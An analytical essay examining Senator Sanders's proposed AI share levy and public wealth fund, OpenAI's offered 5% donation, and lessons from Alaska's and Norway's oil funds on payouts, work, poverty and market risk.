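The Congressional Research Service warns that companies subject to Sanders's tax, or their shareholders, may challenge its constitutionality. It doesn't say on what grounds, but two seem likely. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and Sanders offers none. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on AI companies.

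Sanders's drafters seem to have prepared for both objections. They call the levy an excise tax on AI activity, and excises do not have to be apportioned among the states by population. Courts also seldom treat even a heavy tax as a taking. But the outcome is uncertain, because this levy, unlike an ordinary excise, takes votes and board seats as well as money, and a court might well decide that it is not an excise.

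A donation such as OpenAI's avoids the question of compensation if it is voluntary. Axios pointed out in July that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A company in that position may feel that refusing is too risky, as Intel's directors apparently did.

### Lost investment

American Action Forum argues that government directors would create perverse incentives, which could deprive consumers of new products and slow innovation. Other analysts told Beecher Local (*Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*, 2026) that the bill would drive AI companies offshore, and one called it "nutty".

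The rule on later share issues makes the worry about investment more serious than these critics suggest. Suppose that a company sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre that turns out to be worth exactly that. It must give the fund as many shares as it sells, which keeps the fund's stake at half. The company is worth $10 billion more, so the fund gains $5 billion. The new investors receive shares worth the $10 billion they paid. The older private shareholders must therefore lose $5 billion. In general they lose on any project unless

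value of the project > 2 × its cost

Few investments are that good. A company could avoid the penalty by borrowing, since loans create no new shares, but an industry with a lot of debt is more likely to collapse if AI falls short of expectations. A single donation of 5% of a company's shares would not create this penalty, because the company would owe nothing on shares it issued later.

Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down", so he sees some lost investment as a benefit. The Congressional Research Service also points out that investors in past technologies, from canals to the internet, often built too much, and that the whole economy may suffer when such a boom ends. But the tax would discourage useful projects as much as wasteful ones.

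His bill also contains rules against moving offshore. The government would still tax a company as American after it re-registered abroad if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. A company with substantial operations in its new country would be exempt. The rules could not stop engineers from founding their next company in London or Toronto, where they would not lose half of it once its sales reached $200 million.

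### A regulator with a stake in the companies

Leddy reports that DeHaven doubts the government can stay neutral towards companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but make a similar objection. They expect that if the public's money grows with Nvidia's share price, the fund's managers will support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor would. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the plan because the billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in stock.

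The senator's bill would reduce this danger by giving the shares to a commission that does not regulate the companies and has goals other than profit. Some danger would remain, because Congress writes the rules for AI and would also spend the fund's income. A legislator who had promised voters $1,000 a year would hesitate to vote for a safety law that might halve that payment.

The government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits through the federal corporate tax, so it gains when they do well. A 5% stake would increase that financial interest only slightly, while a 50% stake would nearly triple it.

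### The "stupidity tax" and the fear of government control

David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". He blamed Altman and Amodei for frightening the public with forecasts of massive job losses that they were now withdrawing. He is often quoted as calling the plan itself a "stupidity tax", but he was joking that the heads of the AI companies deserved the tax, and did not assess whether it would work.

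His serious objection is to what he calls "corporate-government fusion". Sacks fears that a government with direct control of AI could use it to watch citizens, enforce political conformity and decide who receives benefits. Sanders's commission would not run any AI system, and the bill forbids it to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. But the president would choose the commission's members, and the commission would have directors on the boards of all the leading developers. A later government could misuse that position. Non-voting shares would meet Sacks's objection but would not provide the control that Sanders wants.

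### Public AI models instead of public shares

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would separate the senator's two goals. They prefer to share the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise on data centres' energy use, or a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. To influence the technology, they propose an "AI Public Option", AI models that public institutions build and run. Private companies would have to match or beat the public model to win customers.

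Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers trained on properly licensed data, using public supercomputers. Sanders and Schneier admit it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they consider it far better on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European regulations.

A public model would give people a choice without making the government depend on AI companies' profits. The pressure it put on those companies would depend on its quality, and matching the leading models would be very expensive. It would help workers who had lost their jobs only through the taxes that Sanders and Schneier propose alongside it. A public model is therefore more an alternative to the senator's board seats than to his fund.

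### Whether shares make companies pay for disruption

Schena is right that owning shares need not make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause, because a stake's value depends on what the company is worth, not directly on how many people its products put out of work. Two $100 billion companies would each give Sanders's fund $50 billion in stock, even if one made software that replaced call-centre workers and the other helped chemists find new drugs.

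The stake also would not change what companies choose to sell. Suppose a new product would earn its maker $100 million and cost workers $300 million in lost wages. If the public owned half the company, private shareholders would still gain $50 million, so they would want to launch it. Under Sanders's bill, only the commission's votes could stop the product.

A tax on profits has the same weakness. For a company that distributes all its profits, it is nearly equivalent to a government stake. Out of every $100 of profit, the company pays $21 in corporate tax and has $79 left for shareholders. A 5% stake gives the government $3.95 of that, as if the tax rate had risen to about 25%. A 50% stake gives it $39.50, as if the rate had risen to 60.5%.

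To make companies pay for disruption, the government would have to charge them according to the harm they cause. American unemployment insurance already works in a similar way, because employers who lay off more workers generally pay higher contributions. But the employer pays that charge, and the AI company that sold it the software pays nothing. Sanders and Schneier call an energy tax a straightforward way to make AI companies pay for social disruption, but a data centre uses electricity whether its models replace clerks or help them.

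The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that Altman's offer is either based on hype or far too small to make up for the damage AI would do. This overlooks the possibility that AI makes its developers rich while displacing relatively few people, in which case 5% of the industry could be enough. The criticism is stronger if AI becomes cheap and displaces many people, because developers' profits could then be small and the damage large.

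Shares and profit taxes differ most in when they bring in money. If a company earns $10 billion and reinvests all of it, a profit tax takes up to $2.1 billion that year, while a fund that owns half the company receives no cash. If the company makes a loss, the tax brings in nothing, but the government can still sell its shares to investors who expect profits later. Investors value 5% of OpenAI at $42.6 billion even though the company is losing money.

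OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests studying windfall taxes, which apply only to unusually high profits, alongside public wealth funds. A well-designed windfall tax would discourage investment less than Sanders's share levy, since a project with ordinary returns would owe nothing extra, but it would raise nothing until companies made unusually high profits. To support workers who lose their jobs while AI companies are still making losses, a government could sell AI shares or tax energy and tokens, which the companies use whether or not they make a profit.

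## What existing public wealth funds show

Nobody has run a fund like those Sanders and Altman propose, so the best evidence on how one might work comes from funds built on oil revenue. Alaska has paid residents a share of its fund's income every year since 1982. Norway's fund is more than 20 times as large but makes no direct payments to residents.

### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaska's legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million in the 1970s, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). Voters responded in 1976 with a constitutional amendment that requires at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income to go into the Permanent Fund. A statute raises this to 50% for leases issued after 1979. The state must make these deposits even when its budget is in deficit, although Schena describes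 the savings as oil revenue "surpluses".

The fund has two parts, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The principal holds the royalties, and spending it would require another constitutional amendment. The earnings reserve holds investment income, including profits on sales, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote. Managers invest both parts together. Listed shares make up only about 35% of the holdings, according to the corporation's *Committed to Alaskans*, and the rest is mostly in bonds, private companies, property and infrastructure.

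Each year the state may withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the average covers fiscal 2021 to 2025:

0.05 × $79.9 billion = $4.0 billion

The yearly transfer from Alaska's fund pays for the citizen payments and public services, and now supplies more than 66% of the state's general fund revenue. The state has relied on this transfer since fiscal 2019 whatever the price of oil, so Schena's description of the fund as a buffer for when oil prices drop understates its role.

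His figure of $91 billion for the fund's size is accurate for June. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) gives an audited total of $91.9 billion at the end of that month. By 31 July, when Fortune published his article, the total was $87.9 billion, a drop of $4 billion that almost exactly matches the size of the yearly transfer. The fund no longer depends much on oil. In fiscal 2026 it received $535 million in royalties and had a net income of $10.1 billion, including paper gains.

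### How politicians changed the payment

Alaskan law still contains a formula for the citizen payment:

payment = 0.5 × 0.21 × (fund's net income over five years) / number of eligible residents

Since 21% of five years' income is about one average year's income, the formula gives residents roughly half of what the fund earns in a typical year. Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.140. Income* (2018) excludes paper gains from that income. Every eligible adult and child gets the same amount. The legislature first wanted to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

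The state followed the formula for more than three decades. In 2016 the legislature approved the usual transfer, an estimated $1.36 billion, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. State Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula was a standing commitment, so the money needed no yearly approval and the governor had nothing to veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected their argument and upheld the veto. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, Justice Winfree (2017) explained that Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark revenue in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties going into the fund, but not for income coming out of it. The payment therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding", according to the ruling, as quoted by iNFOnews.

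Legislators have set the amount themselves ever since. In 2017 they chose $1,100, while Alaska Dispatch News (2017) estimated that the formula would have given about $2,350. KYUK (2024) reported that in 2023 and 2024 legislators gave residents a quarter of the yearly transfer and kept the rest for services. The table's figures for regular payments up to 2015 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue, and its figure for the 2008 rebate comes from Polar Journal.

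| Year | Payment | How the state arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2008 | $3,269 | $2,069 from the formula, plus a $1,200 rebate |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula, for the last time |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Formula, cut by the governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Legislature's choice |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $2,622, plus $662 for energy costs |
| 2024 | $1,702 | A quarter of the transfer, plus $298 for energy costs |
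| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature's choice |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

Schena's figures for the payments are correct but include additions to the regular dividend. His peak of more than $3,200 in 2022 includes a one-time benefit of $662. Adjusted for inflation, the 2008 payment was larger, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2022). The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirms the $1,200 for 2026, which includes $200 that the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices. The regular $1,000 matches the 2025 payment, which was the lowest ever after inflation, Sabbatini reported.

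Governor Mike Dunleavy called Alaska's record dividend "a political decision" that followed no formula, according to the Office of the Governor of Alaska's *2022 Permanent Fund Dividend Hits a Record $3,284.00* (2022). The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that since 2020, legislators have approved larger payments in election years than in other years.

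Smaller payments may be consistent with the fund's purpose. University of Alaska Anchorage's *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (2017) points out that the fund was originally intended to pay for public services as oil revenue declined. But Alaska's experience indicates that constitutional rules last longer than statutory ones. The constitutional protection of the principal has held for 50 years, while legislators abandoned the statutory payment formula once the budget ran short. In fiscal 2026, they also skipped an estimated $1.5 billion transfer that protects the principal against inflation. A federal formula for displaced workers would also be an ordinary statute, so a later Congress could change it.

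### Payments and work

Jones and Marinescu tested whether some people work less when a fund pays everyone. They studied Alaska, where nearly everybody receives the payment, which leaves no untreated group to compare. They therefore used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that resembles Alaska before the payments began. For employment, the mix that best matched Alaska from 1977 to 1981 consisted of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They compared Alaska with this mix from 1982 to 2014.

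The share of Alaskans with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +3.3. Chance could produce a gap of this size: about 94% of 1,836 placebo tests, which repeated the comparison with other states and starting years, gave a larger one. But part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points from a base of about 10% of the population, with the increase concentrated among married women.

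Jones and Marinescu suggest that residents spent the money locally, which created jobs and offset any wish to work less. Earlier research on lottery winners implies that payments of this size would lower employment by 1.7 points, while research on public spending implies that the extra demand would raise it by 1.0 point. The study rules out a collapse in employment, but its interval includes both the net effect of −0.7 and the full −1.7, so it can't establish that local spending made up for people working less. The part-time result is also fragile, since it shrinks to almost nothing when Washington is the only comparison state.

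Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, doubt that anyone can isolate the long-run effect of Alaska's payment, because the Trans-Alaska Pipeline opened only five years before the first payment and the state repealed its income tax in 1980. Jones and Marinescu looked for an effect of the tax repeal and found none, but had less than two years of data between the repeal and the first payment.

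Bibler and colleagues instead used year-to-year changes in the payment's size from 1994 to 2017, and compared the months after it arrived with other months. An extra $1,000 per person reduced employed women's work by 1.25 hours a week in the following months and raised men's probability of having a job by 1.7 percentage points. Together, these effects amount to a small fall in labour of 0.8% over the year. The method would not detect any habits that people form over decades.

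These findings are relevant to Sanders's $1,000 a year, which is close to what Alaska pays, but they provide little evidence of how people would respond to an income large enough to live on.

### Payments and poverty

The evidence on poverty is more favourable. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimates that the payment has reduced the number of Alaskans below the federal poverty line by 20% to 40% since 1990. Berman used individual census records, corrected for children's payments, which official statistics undercount. At the upper end of the estimates, about 15% of Alaska's children would live in poor families in most years without the payment, instead of 10%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, the payment lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%.

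These are only the direct effects of the money on a household's recorded income. They leave out what the state might have done for poor residents with the same money. The effect has also weakened since 2000 as inflation has eroded the payment. A payment of $1,000 can lift a family just below the poverty line above it, but it replaces very little of a displaced worker's lost salary.

### Norway's fund

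Norway's government puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund that it established in 1990. Prospect values the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies as well as bonds and property, and may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company. It owns more than 2% of all European shares.

Under a 2001 guideline, the government should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it has estimated at 3% a year since 2017. It may spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. The money goes into the national budget, so Norwegians receive it as public services and benefits. A Norwegian who loses a job to AI would get help from the ordinary welfare state, without having to prove what caused the loss.

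Dividing each fund's value by the number of people it serves gives a per-person amount to compare with Sanders's promise. For Alaska, that number is the 634,000 people who received the payment in 2022.

| Fund | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | $390,000 | None |
| Alaska | $145,000 | $1,200 in 2026 |
| Sanders's fund, at his office's estimate | $20,600 | $1,029 |
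| 5% of the same companies | $2,060 | $103 |

Alaska's fund holds about seven times as much per person as Sanders's would, yet its payments are about the same size. Alaska could pay each person roughly $6,300 if it paid out the whole $4.0 billion transfer, but it spends most of the money on services. Sanders's bill would let Congress do the same, and his $1,000 estimate depends on Congress choosing not to.

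Prospect also warns that a government may protect the industry that finances its fund, and notes that Norway still issues licences for Arctic oil and gas. Norway would have a motive to do so even without a fund, because it would still collect the revenue. An AI fund, by contrast, would give a government an added motive to protect the AI industry.

### AI-focused funds abroad

Schena cites plans for AI-focused funds in Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia to argue that an American fund to protect workers from AI would not be the first. That comparison is doubtful, because the best-known programmes in these countries exist to build AI industries.

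Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which dates from 1971, set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025. South Korea announced a 150 trillion won fund that year for AI, chips and other strategic industries. Britain set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, and Canada committed C$2 billion to computing capacity for AI. Only the Saudi fund is clearly a sovereign wealth fund in Schena's sense, and it invests in many industries rather than specialising in AI. None of the four was designed to pay citizens or displaced workers. Schena does not say which funds he means, so he may have newer plans in mind.

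The Saudi fund is also a warning about governance. The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?* contrasts it with Norway's fund and criticises the Saudi fund's golf league, LIV Golf, which lost $6 billion.

### Saving a windfall and running a deficit

Alaska and Norway invested income from oil in many other industries. A fund that kept its shares in AI companies would leave the public's money concentrated in the AI industry.

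The United States also has no surplus to save. According to Prospect, economists on the left and right have warned that a federal fund would mean more debt. If the government borrowed $100 billion at 4% and bought shares that returned 7%, it would gain $3 billion a year. But if the shares lost half their value, it would still owe $100 billion and own only $50 billion in shares.

Supporters can reply that a levy or donation requires no borrowing, because the companies hand over the shares. But a government in debt could sell those shares and borrow less, so keeping them carries much the same financial risk as borrowing to buy them. Alaska's experience offers some support for keeping them. The state kept its fund through the deficits of the 2010s and cut payments to citizens instead, so a government can hold a fund while running a deficit, though the public may not receive much from it.

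Oil also runs out, which is a reason to save for later generations. Job losses from AI might be concentrated in one difficult decade, in which case a temporary fund could be more useful. The Fulcrum describes Altman's plan as a trust that would sell its $800 billion in assets over ten years, although other reports compare it to Alaska's permanent fund. Before investment returns, selling everything over ten years would provide $80 billion a year, while withdrawing 5% a year would provide $40 billion. With 1.5 million workers displaced a year, that is about $53,000 or $27,000 each. The Fulcrum objects that the money would be gone after a decade, which would be a problem if the job losses continued.

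### What a fall in AI shares would do

Intel's shares lost more than half their value in just over five months of 2026, so a 50% fall in AI shares is plausible. The table shows the effect of such a fall on three funds that each start with $100 billion and pay out 5% of their value, or $5 billion. AI shares here are shares in the seven largest American technology companies. Prospect puts these companies at about a third of the S&P 500, and the last row assumes that they make up the same proportion of the listed shares in a fund with Alaska's mix of assets.

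| Fund | Share in AI companies | Value after the fall | Yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies only | 100% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| S&P 500 | 33% | $83 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Alaska's mix | 12% | $94 billion | $4.7 billion |

The example understates the broader funds' likely losses because it holds all other prices steady, whereas a crash in AI shares would probably lower many other companies' share prices too.

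Basing payments on the fund's average value over several years, as Alaska does, would delay the cut in payments but not prevent it. If the AI-only fund used a five-year average, and one of those years came after the crash, it would pay out $4.5 billion. This would be 9% of what it had left, so it would be selling shares quickly at low prices. Alaska can also spend only its fund's earnings reserve. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation warns that if the reserve ran down, the state could run short of money for both payments and services, even with tens of billions of dollars in the principal.

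The Nasdaq index, which is heavy in technology companies, took until 2015 to regain its peak of March 2000. The Fulcrum is therefore wrong to dismiss the danger of a crash by claiming that investments in the main American share indexes have risen over every period of five to ten years.

### Whether the money would arrive when workers needed it

Diversifying a fund's investments makes it safer but can also make it worse insurance against losses from AI. Good insurance pays most when the loss is greatest, and a fund of AI shares would do that only in some circumstances.

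| What happens | Job losses | AI-only fund | Broad fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many workers and its developers keep the profits | High | Gains most | Gains somewhat |
| AI replaces many workers but competition makes it cheap | High | Loses | May gain, through companies that use AI |
| AI disappoints and investment collapses | High, because of a recession | Loses most | Loses |
| AI makes workers more productive and its developers prosper | Low | Gains | Gains |

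Concentration helps displaced workers only in the first case, and even then the fund might be too small. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so the $350 billion yearly payout from Sanders's fund would replace about 3% of their wages. If the fund doubled in value, it could replace 6%.

Share prices also reflect the profits investors expect, so they may peak years before most of the job losses. A fund could guard against this by gradually selling AI shares while prices were high and buying a broad range of other investments, much as Alaska and Norway did with their oil money. Each sale would make the money safer for workers but reduce the public's voting power in AI companies.
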